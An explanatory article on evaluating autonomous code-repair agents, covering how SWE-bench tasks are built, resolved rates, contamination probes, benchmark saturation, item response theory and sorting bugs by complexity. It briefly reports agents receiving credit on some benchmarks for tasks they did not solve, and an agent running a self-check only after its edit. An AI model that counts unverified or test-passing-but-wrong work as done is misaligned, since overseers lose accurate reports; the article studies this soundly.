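# How to evaluate autonomous code-repair agents: benchmark design, statistical reporting and bug-label reliability

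## What does a bug-repair benchmark measure?

An autonomous code-repair agent (repair agent) is a language model with tools that reads a bug report, searches the program's source code, and edits that code to fix the bug without human help. A benchmark for repair agents is a fixed collection of past bugs together with a program that grades each proposed fix. The usual score is the share of bugs that an agent fixes. Researchers rank agents by these scores, and AI companies quote them when they release new models.

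A bug-repair benchmark measures how often one agent, on one set of old bugs from public projects, produces a change that passes tests written by the projects' own developers. This is narrower than skill at fixing bugs, and how well it indicates that skill depends on how the benchmark's makers chose the bugs and how they grade the fixes.

### From bug report to patch

A language model only produces text, so it needs a scaffold to repair code. The scaffold is the software that gives the model tools, instructions and limits. It writes the prompt, extracts the command from the model's reply, runs it, and puts the output into the next prompt. This loop repeats until the model submits its work or runs out of budget. Anthropic and most of the field use "agent" to mean the model and scaffold together.

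A benchmark score measures a model and its scaffold together, so a score for "GPT-4 Turbo" means little without the name of the scaffold. Scaffolds vary widely. Anthropic's 2024 scaffold had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) describes a more elaborate one, with search commands, a viewer that shows at most 100 lines of a file at a time, an editor that discards edits containing syntax errors, and a spending limit of $4 per bug. Yang and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on the same 300 tasks in three ways. It solved 54 with SWE-agent, 33 with a plain Linux command line, and 8 when a search program pasted in some relevant files and the model had to write its fix in one go.

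Yang and colleagues also print the complete logs of several repairs. One repair was to the Python library requests, which sends web requests. Python 3 distinguishes ordinary text from byte strings, which programmers write with a leading b, as in `b'GET'`. A user reported that one line of the library, `method = builtin_str(method)`, converted the byte string `b'GET'` into text that still contained the b and the quotation marks. The server did not accept this as a valid request and returned "404 Not Found".

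The agent, GPT-4 Turbo in SWE-agent, received that report and a copy of the library's code. It searched for `sessions.py`, the file the user had mentioned, and got two matches. It opened the one in the source directory rather than the copy left over from the build. The file has 671 lines, so the agent searched inside it for `builtin_str`, found the call at line 428 and jumped there. It inserted three lines above the call: a comment, a check for whether the method is a byte string, and a conversion to ordinary text if so. Then it wrote a short script that sends a request with `b'GET'`, ran it, got the success code 200, deleted the script and submitted, using ten commands in total.

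SWE-agent's instructions recommend reproducing the bug before changing the code, but here the agent wrote its script after the edit and never ran it on the broken version. The script's success is therefore weak evidence that the edit fixed the bug, because the script might have succeeded without the edit. Weak self-checks like this are one reason a benchmark needs a grader that the agent does not control.

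The agent submits a patch, a file that lists the lines to add and remove. The developers' own fix, the reference patch (many papers say "gold patch"), replaced `builtin_str` with `to_native_string`, a helper function already in the library. Yang and colleagues judge that the two patches behave identically, although the agent's version duplicates existing code and so might be harder to maintain. The agent's patch passed the grading tests, and the benchmark counts it as a full success.

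### How a task comes out of a project's history

The requests bug is one of 2,294 tasks in SWE-bench, the benchmark on which much of this field rests. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, built it from the public records of GitHub, a site where programmers store code and discuss it. Users there file "issues", which report bugs or ask for features. Developers respond with "pull requests", bundles of changes that the project's maintainers can merge into the code. A merged pull request that resolves an issue and also changes the project's tests contains nearly everything that a task needs:

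- The bug report is the text of the issue, plus any comments older than the pull request's first commit, since later ones might give away the solution.
- The starting code is a snapshot of the project from just before the pull request.
- The reference patch consists of the pull request's changes to ordinary files.
- The hidden tests, which the agent does not see, come from the test files that the pull request changed.

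To check each candidate, Jimenez and colleagues then installed the snapshot, added and ran the new tests, applied the reference patch, and ran the tests again. Tests that fail before the reference patch and pass after it are called "fail-to-pass" tests and provide evidence that a fix works. Tests that pass both times are called "pass-to-pass" tests and check that a fix doesn't break something else. They discarded candidates with no fail-to-pass tests.

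For the requests bug, a natural fail-to-pass test would send a request with a byte string as its method and check the reply. The library's test suite has a test like this. Supermodel Tools' index of the library's code includes an entry for it, *test_encoded_methods()*, which shows that it calls the library with `b"GET"` and cites issue 2316. The benchmark numbers its tasks by pull request, and this one is 2317, so the test was very probably added with the fix.

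The filters remove most pull requests. Jimenez and colleagues started with about 93,000 from 12 popular Python projects, narrowed them to 11,407 candidates, and kept 2,294 as tasks. The requests library's 2,344 pull requests yielded 44 tasks. Tasks often have few tests for what matters most, whether the reported problem is gone. The median task has 51 pass-to-pass tests but only one fail-to-pass test, and 60% of tasks have exactly one fail-to-pass test.

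Not every SWE-bench task is a bug fix. Jimenez and colleagues found 2,289 tags on the underlying issues, of which 442 mark a bug and 167 a requested feature. Most of the rest describe a topic or a level of difficulty. An evaluator who wants to score bug repair alone therefore has to select the bugs. SWE-bench Lite, the 300-task subset on which Yang and colleagues compared their scaffolds, focuses on bug fixes for roughly this reason.

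A snapshot also has to keep the agent from seeing later changes to the code. Repositories store their own history, so a careless copy would include the developers' fix. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the research group's account of how it runs a later version of the benchmark, lists two precautions: deleting all history after the date of the issue and cutting the agent off from the network.

### From verdicts to a resolved rate

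An agent's submitted patch goes to the verifier, which consists of the hidden tests and the program that runs them and converts their output to pass or fail. In SWE-bench, the verifier restores the snapshot, installs the project, adds the hidden tests, applies the agent's patch and runs the tests. A patch that cannot be applied scores zero, and a test missing from the output counts as failed.

The verdict is all or nothing. For task *i*, let *r*ᵢ be 1 if every fail-to-pass test and every pass-to-pass test passes with the agent's patch in place, and 0 otherwise. With *n* tasks, the resolved rate is

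*R* = (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ) / *n*.

SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo resolved 286 of the 2,294 tasks, so its resolution rate is *R* = 286 / 2,294 = 12.47%. A patch that fixes the reported bug but breaks one of 51 older tests scores zero, the same as an empty patch. Other names for *R* in the literature are "% Resolved", "pass@1" and, confusingly, "precision". *R* describes one run, in which the agent attempts every task in the benchmark once.

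A patch is called plausible if it passes the tests used to judge it, whether or not it is correct. The patch in the requests case was also correct, as far as Yang and colleagues could tell. Another of their logs contains a plausible patch that behaves differently from the developers' fix. Pylint, a program that looks for faults in Python code, can warn about comments that begin with a tag such as `TODO`, but it missed tags made entirely of punctuation, such as `???`. The agent changed the search pattern so that a tag may end before any character other than a letter, digit or underscore. The developers' pattern is stricter and requires a colon, white space or the end of the text after the tag. Both patches pass every test, but a comment that reads `# TODO-list` triggers a warning only under the agent's patch. Yang and colleagues note that the agent's version may have side effects that the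 existing tests do not catch.

Tests also sometimes reject correct fixes. Anthropic's engineers observed that an agent often treats a task as solved when the verifier records a failure, because the agent never sees the hidden tests. Some of these failed patches were superficial and deserved to fail, but others solved the problem in a way that the original developers' tests did not allow for.

### From Defects4J to SWE-Bench Pro

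Automatic program repair is older than large language models, and one of its most widely used benchmarks has been Defects4J, which René Just, Darioush Jalali and Michael Ernst published in 2014. Martinez and Franch (2025), in *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards*, describe it as a collection of more than 800 real bugs from open-source Java libraries, each with tests that expose the bug. A repair tool could try one edit after another until those tests passed. But the tests come from the commit that fixed the bug, or from a later one, so a developer who has just received a bug report doesn't have them. SWE-bench gave the agent only the report and the code, which suited language models because they can read ordinary English. The SWE-bench website gives 1.96% as the best score at its release in October 2023, before SWE-agent raised it to 12.47%.

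Jimenez and colleagues had selected the SWE-bench tasks almost entirely by program, and some turned out to be unfair or impossible. OpenAI therefore had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks, and in August 2024 released the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. It soon displaced the alternatives. Martinez and Franch (2026), in *What's in a Benchmark?*, counted 133 entries on its public leaderboard by September 2025, against 79 for SWE-bench Lite, where new entries had almost stopped. The best Verified scores then climbed to about 80% and slowed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributed the slowdown partly to flawed tests that the review had missed, and warned that some of the fixes had appeared in models' training data. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer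 benchmark with fewer signs of such exposure, until it had built its own evaluations.

### How a score can mislead

Suppose agent A resolves 300 of 500 tasks (60%) and agent B resolves 285 (57%), and someone concludes that A is better at repairing bugs. That conclusion can be wrong for five reasons, and addressing one does little to address the others.

- The bugs may be unrepresentative. Success on well-known Python libraries, whose fixes a model may have seen in training, can say little about a company's private code in another language.
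- The verdicts may be wrong. A's lead could consist of patches that pass the tests and leave the bug in place, or B could have lost credit for good fixes that the tests did not anticipate.
- The result might differ on a second run. A language model's output is partly random, so the same agent can fix a bug in one attempt and miss it in the next, and 15 tasks may lie within that wobble.
- The analyst may test the comparison badly. Both agents tried the same 500 bugs, so the evidence lies in the bugs that one agent fixed and the other did not, and a calculation that treats the two scores as results from separate sets of bugs ignores this.
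- The bug labels may be unreliable. A claim that A is better "on complex bugs" presupposes that somebody has sorted the bugs by complexity, and if a second person would have sorted them differently, A's advantage may vanish with the new labels.

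## What makes a set of bugs realistic and informative?

A set of bugs is realistic if it resembles the bugs an agent will meet in use. It is informative if the agents being compared get different results on it. These requirements can conflict. Suppose most of a company's bugs are routine ones that any recent agent fixes. A random sample of the company's bugs is realistic, but every agent will score close to 100% and the company won't learn which one to use. If it keeps only the bugs that agents often fail to fix, the scores will differ more, but the agent with the highest score may not be the best one for the company's ordinary work.

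### Where the bugs come from

Most benchmarks for repair agents, including SWE-bench, take their bugs from the history of public projects. These are real bugs in full-sized programs, and collecting them can be automated. Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-rebench*, started with about 450,000 pull requests from more than 30,000 Python repositories and ended with 21,336 tasks. They kept only pull requests that changed tests and touched at most 15 files. They also relied on a language model to work out how to install each project, which succeeded for at least one task in only 31% of repositories. Automatic filtering therefore excludes most bugs in software that is poorly tested or hard to install. Another drawback is that the bug reports and fixes are public, so models may have trained on them.

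An evaluator can instead create bugs by breaking working code. Ouyang, Yang and Zhang (2024) made 1,700 bugs by changing single operators or values in Java programs, such as replacing `==` with `>=`. This method can produce any number of bugs with known causes, which makes it useful for diagnosing a repair tool's weaknesses. TBar, an older tool that applies hand-written templates, fixed only 19 of 100 bugs in which a number or piece of text in the code had the wrong value. Ouyang and colleagues found that TBar replaced whole numbers only with the same number in decimal form and could not replace text at all. But these bugs come with no bug reports to interpret, and a single wrong symbol is simpler than many real faults.

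Programming contests supply short programs with exact specifications, which make it easy to define a correct fix. QuixBugs, a set of 40 small programs with one faulty line each, comes from one such contest. Its programs are mostly textbook algorithms that appear many times in models' training data, and they are far too small to test whether an agent can find a bug in a large repository. Exact specifications also don't guarantee good tests. Ouyang and colleagues cite a study of ten older repair tools on QuixBugs in which 53.3% of the plausible patches (those that passed the tests) were wrong.

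The last option is to pay programmers to write new tasks. The startup Datacurve did this for DeepSWE, which has 113 tasks in 91 public repositories. Epoch AI notes that Datacurve never submitted the solutions to the projects, so there was no public fix for a model to learn. Datacurve also wrote a verifier for each task by hand, and in its own audit these made far fewer grading errors than SWE-Bench Pro's. This approach is expensive, produces few tasks, and loses some realism, since the tasks come from an author's idea of what is plausible instead of a user's complaint. VentureBeat reported at the launch in May 2026 that DeepSWE has few tasks about locating bugs and none in C++ or Java, which makes its scores weak evidence about bug repair in particular.

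### Contamination

Contamination means that a model's training data included a benchmark's tasks or their solutions. An agent can then recall a fix it could not have worked out, so its score overstates how well it would repair new bugs.

In February 2026, OpenAI looked for contamination by having one model question others. GPT-5 received the identifier, bug report, reference patch and hidden tests of each task in SWE-bench Verified. It then had 15 turns to get details of the task from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash. A judge model rated how much each reply revealed, and in the cases where the replies revealed most, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not disclosed the answer itself.

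All three models had memorized details of some tasks. Given only the identifier of a task from Django, a Python web framework, Gemini 3 Flash produced the substance of the bug report and the fix with its exact line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method changed by a fix to the astronomy library Astropy, and quoted a code comment from the fix word for word. GPT-5.2 had more help, a hint that a login function should not query the database when the username is missing. A good programmer could guess most of the fix from that, but GPT-5.2 also covered a missing password, which is in the real fix but not in the hint.

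These probes show that the models had seen some tasks. They do not measure how much this raises scores, because a model that can recite a fix might also have found it unaided. OpenAI has more direct evidence from GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the bug report does not ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentions that Django added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. Keeping the reference patches out of the training data would not have prevented this, since the documentation of later versions contains the same detail.

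OpenAI found fewer and milder cases of contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, where no model reproduced a complete reference patch word for word. Scores can also be inflated without contamination, because agents have received credit on some benchmarks for tasks they did not solve.

Ma, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *BloomAPR*, tried to measure how scores change when recall no longer helps. They tested two repair systems on 217 bugs from Defects4J, the older Java benchmark, running each system with GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 and StarCoder 2. As far as they could establish, all three models had trained on Defects4J. The six combinations found plausible patches for 54% to 82% of the bugs. Ma and colleagues then searched other public projects for code resembling the fixed versions, had GPT-4o inject the same kinds of bugs into it, and ran the systems again. This time the systems fixed only 13% to 41%.

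The two sets of figures are not directly comparable. An original bug counted as fixed if one patch passed the tests. An injected bug existed in up to five versions, and Ma and colleagues generally counted it as fixed only if a system repaired more than one. Counting a bug as fixed when any version is repaired raises the injected scores to between 26% and 60%. These are still lower than the scores on the originals, even though the systems now have several chances at most bugs. The sets of bugs also differ, because some originals had no counterpart in other projects. The reported percentages are all multiples of 1/104, which suggests that the second test included only about half of the 217 bugs.

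Memory probably explains only part of the remaining drop, because the new projects also had unfamiliar dependencies and more surrounding code. In another test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote small standalone programs with the same underlying faults. The models could not have seen these programs either, yet they produced patches that passed the tests for 89% to 99% of the bugs, more than for the originals. Many of those patches were wrong, but the result still suggests that the size and complexity of the surrounding code matter a great deal. All three models are now old, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current agents.

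### Fresh, private and rewritten tasks

One remedy is to use bugs that are newer than the model. Badertdinov and colleagues keep collecting new bugs for SWE-rebench, and they flag any result that includes a bug older than the model's release. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) lists SWE-bench-Live as another benchmark that does this. Scores on fresh bugs can be much lower. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 solved 39.7% of SWE-bench Verified but only 21.3% of SWE-rebench's tasks from March and April 2025.

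Newer bugs also differ in difficulty, so contamination may not explain all of the difference in scores. People screened the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, whereas SWE-rebench relies on a model to predict whether a task's tests are fair. In validation, that model was right 67% of the time, compared with 56% for always giving the more common answer. Badertdinov and colleagues acknowledge that some of their tasks may be impossible to solve from the bug report, which would lower every agent's score.

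A lower score on newer bugs can be misleading as evidence that a tool memorised the older ones. Ouyang and colleagues compared 12 older repair tools on 76 simple bugs from an early version of Defects4J and 64 added later, and 9 of the tools did worse on the newer bugs. TBar fell from 42% to 12.5%, although it has no training data and so cannot have memorised anything. Its designers may have written its templates with the early bugs in mind, or the newer bugs may suit templates less well. AlphaRepair, which uses a large language model, fell only from 38% to 33%.

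A better check is to compare the gap between two models on the old tasks with the gap on the fresh ones. Extra difficulty should hurt both models, whereas contamination helps only a model trained on the old tasks. DeepSeek-V3's March version beat its December version by 4.5 points on SWE-bench Verified but trailed it by 0.6 on the fresh tasks. One would expect this if the later version had been trained on more of SWE-bench, or if its makers had tuned it for similar tasks. But the evidence is weak, because random variation between runs could hide a real gain of two or three points on the fresh tasks.

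Privately written tasks have the same problem with difficulty. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on SWE-Bench Pro and 0% on DeepSWE, but a weak model could easily show that drop without any contamination, because DeepSWE's tasks are larger. Its reference solutions add 668 lines of code on average, against 120 for SWE-Bench Pro, and its instructions are less than half as long. VentureBeat suggests that such models had been doing too well on easier and possibly contaminated benchmarks, which may also be true. Datacurve has since published all of DeepSWE's tasks on GitHub, so models trained since May 2026 may have seen them. OpenAI still recommends privately written tasks, though it admits that they take a lot of resources.

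Rewriting known tasks keeps the bug the same and changes only the code around it. In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) did this for 54 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. They renamed variables, swapped the branches of if-statements, added code that never runs and made other changes that don't affect a program's behaviour. They ran four models in two scaffolds, 20 times on each original task and once on each of 20 rewritten versions.

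Counting the two benchmarks separately, this gives 16 comparisons. The average resolved rate fell in 13 of them, by at most 6.7 points, and in 6 of those the fall was larger than chance would readily explain. Three tasks accounted for about two thirds of the largest fall. Ma and colleagues had found much larger effects with older models, where replacing function and variable names with meaningless strings cut the number of plausible patches by 37% to 64%. The tasks and rewrites differ between the two studies, but newer agents probably depend less on the exact wording of the code.

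I would be wrong, however, to treat a small fall as proof that a model has not memorised the fixes.

Mahmud and colleagues rewrote the code but left the bug reports unchanged, and a model can recognise a familiar task from its report. Their experiment therefore measures sensitivity to how code looks, not the effect of having seen a task before. Rewriting also makes the code somewhat less realistic. Agents sometimes noticed that it looked artificial and undid the changes.

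### When every agent passes

A bug that every agent fixes cannot separate them, and neither can one that no agent fixes.

The Rasch model, a standard tool for analysing exams, makes this more precise. Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* page applies a version of it to 36,289 verdicts on that benchmark. In its simplest form, an agent with ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *z* with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *z*)).

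When an agent's ability *θ* equals a task's difficulty, its probability *p* of solving the task is one half. The information one verdict gives about *θ* is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is 50% and about 0.01 when *p* is 99%. About 25 tasks that an agent solves 99% of the time therefore give as much information about its ability as one task that it solves half the time.

A benchmark is saturated when the best agents solve nearly all of it. The Stanford lab does not class DeepSWE as saturated, but SWE-Bench Pro V2 is close. This is the set of 642 tasks that Dan and colleagues released after repairing 391 of the original 731 and discarding 89. They also picked out 51 of the 642 as a "Hard split". These are the scores of eight of the eleven agents they tested:

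| Model | All 642 tasks | Hard split (51 tasks) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.1% | 92.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 88.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.2% | 88.2% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 56.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87.2% | 52.9% |

On the full set, Opus 5 fails four tasks and Fable 5.1 fails six. Dan and colleagues conclude that such small differences among the strongest agents do not reflect differences in capability. The full set still separates these agents from weaker and cheaper ones, and many users will be choosing between the two groups.

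The Hard split widens the range from 12 points to 45, but it doesn't contain more evidence, because all of its tasks are also in the full set. Opus 5 solves 78 more tasks than Haiku 5.5 on the full set, but only 23 more on the Hard split. The full set is therefore better for comparing these two agents, even though the percentage gap is smaller.

The Hard split is more useful when it reveals a specific weakness. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash do about equally well on the other 591 tasks, but on the Hard split Astra solves 46 and Gemini 30. Small gaps are much less informative because each task is worth two percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for Astra's 90.2% success rate (roughly, the range of true rates that fit the result) runs from about 79% to 96%. Dan and colleagues say the split cannot rank the top four agents.

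Dan and colleagues selected tasks that at least two of five model families failed, which gave 54 candidates, and experts then removed three. Selecting tasks by failure tends to include some that the agents failed by chance, and it disadvantages the families whose failures counted, compared with families not used in the selection. The researchers also edited the instructions of 39 of the 51 tasks after choosing them. Some of the original failures may have come from unclear instructions, so those tasks may no longer be hard.

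Bugs labelled "Hard" are hard for particular models at a particular time. Gemini 3.8 Flash beats Claude Sonnet 5 by almost two points on the full set but trails it by 29 points on the Hard split. A company whose bugs resemble the full set would draw the wrong conclusion about which model is better if it used only the Hard split.

The choice of tasks can matter more than the choice of agent. Dan and colleagues ran three models, each in three scaffolds, on all 642 tasks. The task explained 32% of the variation in verdicts, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. Most of the rest was variation between runs.

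### Too few projects

SWE-bench draws on 12 repositories and SWE-Bench Pro V2 on 11. Four projects (Ansible, Open Library, Flipt and Teleport) account for 29 of the 51 tasks in the Hard split. Bugs in one project share code, conventions and testing tools, so an agent that fixes one is more likely to fix another. Fifty bugs from one project therefore provide less evidence of how an agent performs on software in general than fifty bugs from fifty projects, and a margin of error that ignores this will usually be too narrow.

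Newer benchmarks spread their tasks across more repositories. SWE-rebench's benchmark has 294 tasks from 169 repositories, and AI Engineer (2026) reports that DeepSWE has a median of one task per repository. But each extra repository needs its own working installation, and the evaluator has less time to check each one.

Bugs from a varied set of public projects also may not represent those in private code. DeepSWE uses only repositories with at least 500 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, while a company's internal code may have worse documentation and unusual conventions. A company choosing an agent for its own use can instead build tasks from recent bugs in its own repositories. These bugs are realistic for its purposes, and outside models are unlikely to have trained on them, but there may be too few to detect small differences between agents.

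### Would a maintainer merge the fix?

Even with well-chosen bugs, a benchmark that scores fixes by whether they pass tests can give high scores to fixes users don't want. For example, SWE-agent's fix for the requests library passed every test but duplicated existing code, so a maintainer might well have asked for changes.

The coding company Cognition built FrontierCode around this standard. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Introducing FrontierCode* that models have already shown they can write correct code, and that a benchmark should now measure whether the code is good. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page, the agent in that version receives a repository and one real issue, and its patch must pass hidden tests and satisfy a rubric written by maintainers. The rubric covers whether the patch behaves correctly, avoids breaking other things, builds cleanly and follows the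 project's conventions.

This is closer to what a software team needs, but it makes grading less certain. Maintainers can disagree about style, and somebody has to interpret the rubric, whereas a test has a definite result, even when that result is wrong. Epoch AI labels FrontierCode 1.1 "Not enough info" and SWE-bench Verified "Flawed".

*FrontierCode 2.0* (Cognition, October 2026) still grades changes on whether a maintainer would merge them. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports a score of 49.1% on it for Fable 5.2, the best in its comparison. The previous version, Fable 5.1, had solved 99.1% of SWE-Bench Pro V2. The stricter standard probably accounts for some of that gap, but the two benchmarks also use different tasks. An evaluator would have to grade the same patches by both standards to find out how much of the gap the stricter one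 explains.

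## How should bugs be sorted by complexity?

A single resolved rate averages over easy and hard bugs, so it can hide where an agent fails. Suppose two agents try the same 200 bugs, of which 150 are simple and 50 are complex:

| Agent | Simple bugs fixed | Complex bugs fixed | All bugs fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 120 of 150 (80%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 130 of 200 (65%) |
| B | 105 of 150 (70%) | 25 of 50 (50%) | 130 of 200 (65%) |

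The agents tie, but few companies should be indifferent between them. If a share *w* of a company's bugs are complex, the rate it can expect from an agent is

*R* = (1 − *w*) × (rate on simple bugs) + *w* × (rate on complex bugs).

If half of the bugs are complex, A will fix about 50% and B about 60%. If only one in ten is complex, A will fix 74% and B 68%.

A group of bugs, such as "simple" or "complex", is called a stratum (plural "strata"). Researchers assign bugs to strata by the size of the fix, the kinds of edit it needs, how long a person would take to write it, or which agents have repaired the bug.

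### The size of the fix

The most common measure of a bug's complexity is the number of lines, files and hunks (unbroken blocks of changed lines) that the reference patch changes. These counts come straight from the patch, so evaluators who use the same counting rule will get the same answer.

Harder bugs tend to have larger fixes. In *Evaluating Software Development Agents*, Chen and Jiang (2024) studied the top ten agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard in August 2024. Reference patches changed an average of 9.3 lines for the 330 of 500 tasks that at least one agent resolved, and 24.1 lines for the 170 that none resolved.

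Bugs also seem harder for agents to fix when the fix is scattered. In *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, Al-Haque and Johnson (2026) studied 45,769 tasks that one agent (Qwen3-Coder-480B in the OpenHands scaffold) had tried about five times each. They trained a classifier to predict whether any attempt would succeed, using 54 features of the reference patch, the repository and the bug report. The three most useful features were the number of lines deleted, the number of hunks and the average distance between hunks. Higher values of each were associated with failure.

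Features of the repository, such as its number of files, predicted success almost as well as features of the patch. This may be partly because Al-Haque and Johnson assigned individual tasks to the training and test data. Many repositories probably appeared in both, so the program could have learned to recognise a repository by its size and predict its usual success rate. *DARE* (Lee, Jung and Nam, 2026) instead tested its predictions on sets of tasks left out of the training data, although some repositories still overlapped. The size and structure of the reference patch again contributed most to the predictions. Features of the surrounding code and its history had almost no correlation with difficulty (0.03, where 1 would be a perfect match).

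### The kinds of edit

Counting changed lines does not distinguish renaming a variable from adding a condition. An evaluator can tell them apart by comparing the syntax trees of the faulty and fixed programs. A syntax tree represents a program as nested parts, with statements inside functions and expressions inside statements. A tool such as GumTree lists the changes that turn the faulty tree into the fixed one, using four operations: inserting, deleting, relabelling and moving parts.

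*Rethinking Automated Program Repair* (Liu, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2026) sorts bugs by how many of the four kinds of edit the fix needs. Changing `<` to `<=` needs only a relabelling. Putting an existing line inside a new if-statement needs an insertion and a move.

The number of different kinds of edit in a fix doesn't reflect how much code the fix changes. A fix that deletes three functions needs one kind of edit, while a two-line fix may need three kinds. Counting kinds of edit and measuring the amount of code changed can therefore rank the same two bugs in opposite orders.

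### Human estimates of repair time

OpenAI asked the developers who screened the SWE-bench tasks to estimate how long each fix would take an experienced engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. The estimate covers understanding the problem, finding a solution and writing it. The developers chose from four tiers: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and more than four hours.

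Most SWE-bench Verified tasks fall in the lower two tiers. Vals AI, a company that runs benchmarks, counts 194 tasks in the first tier, while OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* reports 196. The second tier has about 260 tasks, the third has 42 and the last has 3.

These repair times are estimates, and nobody timed the repairs. Epoch AI reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found them too optimistic. Different engineers may also give different times for the same bug. The tiers are not independent of the size of the fix, because the annotators could look at the reference patch while they answered. OpenAI also told them to assume that somebody had clarified any report too vague to act on, so the tiers leave out the difficulty of working from vague reports, which agents do face.

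The tiers nevertheless separate bugs well. Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) examined five agents running on GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet in *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability*, first posted in June 2025. The agents resolved 66% to 73% of first-tier tasks but only 4.8% to 19% of those in the one-to-four-hour tier. These ranges seem to describe the runs with Claude, since the agents resolved far fewer tasks with GPT-4o. One agent solved one of the three tasks in the top tier, according to the body of the paper, but none did according to its summary of findings.

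Developers' fixes also got larger with each tier, averaging 1.4 hunks in the first, 2.5 in the second and 6.4 in the third. Both models date from 2024 and newer agents score much higher, so the two models' scores are better evidence that the tiers differ in difficulty than of what agents can do now. Vals AI has since tested 88 models, which differ most clearly in the tier from 15 minutes to an hour.

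### Difficulty inferred from results

An evaluator can also skip the fix and the human judges and ask which bugs agents fail on. Lee and colleagues define the difficulty of a task as

*D* = (agents that failed the task) / (agents that tried it).

This measure is simple, but it depends on which agents attempted the bug. If ten strong agents attempt one bug, ten weak agents attempt another, and five in each group succeed, both bugs have *D* = 0.5, although the first is harder.

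Item response theory, which includes the Rasch model, corrects for this by estimating the agents' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together, choosing the values that best fit the whole table of passes and failures. Suppose the strong agents have ability 2 and the weak ones 0. Half of each group fixed its bug, so the estimated difficulty is 2 for the strong agents' bug and 0 for the weak agents' bug. The Rasch model then predicts that a strong agent would fix the easier bug 88% of the time and that a weak agent would fix the harder one 12% of the time.

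The program can put the two groups on one scale only if something connects them, usually agents that tried both sets of tasks. Leaderboards for different benchmarks seldom list the same agents, but the same models and scaffolds recur on several leaderboards in different combinations. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva et al., 2026) uses these to connect the benchmarks by treating an agent's ability as the sum of its model's ability and its scaffold's.

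A common extension of the Rasch model gives each task *j* a slope *a*ⱼ as well as a difficulty *z*ⱼ, so that agent *i* with ability *θ*ᵢ solves it with probability

*P*ᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−*a*ⱼ(*θ*ᵢ − *z*ⱼ)).

A steep slope means that agents whose ability is slightly above the task's difficulty usually succeed and those slightly below it usually fail. With a slope near zero, success hardly depends on ability, which can indicate faulty tests.

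*BRIDGE* (2026) uses this version and compares the resulting difficulties with human completion times on tasks collected by METR. The two measures largely agree on those tasks. The logarithm of human time accounts for 81% of the variation in difficulty, and each extra unit of difficulty corresponds to about 2.26 times as much human time.

However, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) points out that the numbers have no natural zero or unit. Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. An evaluator therefore cannot label bugs above *z* = 1 "hard" and expect the cut-off to mean the same thing in another analysis.

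### Repair rates on 640 contest bugs

Liu and colleagues provide the most direct test of how complexity affects repair. They collected 1,914 C++ programs submitted in October 2025 to AtCoder, a Japanese programming contest site, and paired incorrect programs with correct ones by the same participant, treating the difference between the two as the fix. They kept the 640 bugs whose fixes stayed within five lines.

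They then ran two repair tools, ChatRepair and CodeCorrector, each with three cheap models: DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. ChatRepair revises its patches in response to failed attempts, while CodeCorrector first analyses the program to infer what kind of repair it needs. The tools received the contest problem, the faulty program with the faulty lines marked, the error message and up to three failed tests, and had up to ten rounds to fix the program. Neither tool had a repository to search, so the results are only indirect evidence about repair agents.

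Liu and colleagues counted a bug as repaired if any of the six combinations of tool and model fixed it:

| Hunks in the fix | Lines per hunk | Bugs | Repaired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | One | 251 | 197 (78.5%) |
| One | More than one | 226 | 113 (50.0%) |
| Several | One in each | 67 | 39 (58.2%) |
| Several | More than one in at least one hunk | 96 | 48 (50.0%) |

Single-line bugs are clearly the easiest to repair, but the repair rate does not keep falling beyond them. It falls more steadily when bugs are sorted by how many kinds of edit they need, from 75.2% for one kind to 57.0% for two, 54.5% for three and 38.6% for all four, though not every step is statistically clear. Liu and colleagues conclude that cheap models keep much of their effectiveness on structurally complex bugs.

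The five-line cap considerably weakens that conclusion. It removed two thirds of the original programs, and Liu and colleagues chose it partly because preliminary tests showed that repair became much harder as fixes grew. The repair rate in the table may level off because the cap excluded the bugs that would have lowered it further. "Complex" here means a fix of a few lines in more than one place, whereas in SWE-bench Verified's one-to-four-hour tier, the developers' fixes touch more than six places in two files on average.

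Contest bugs come with an exact problem statement instead of a user's complaint, and the agent doesn't have to search thousands of files. Complexity probably matters more in a large repository, where the agent also has to find each additional place to edit. Repair rates could be higher or lower there, since a one-line mistake in a contest algorithm can take more insight to fix than a routine bug in a library.

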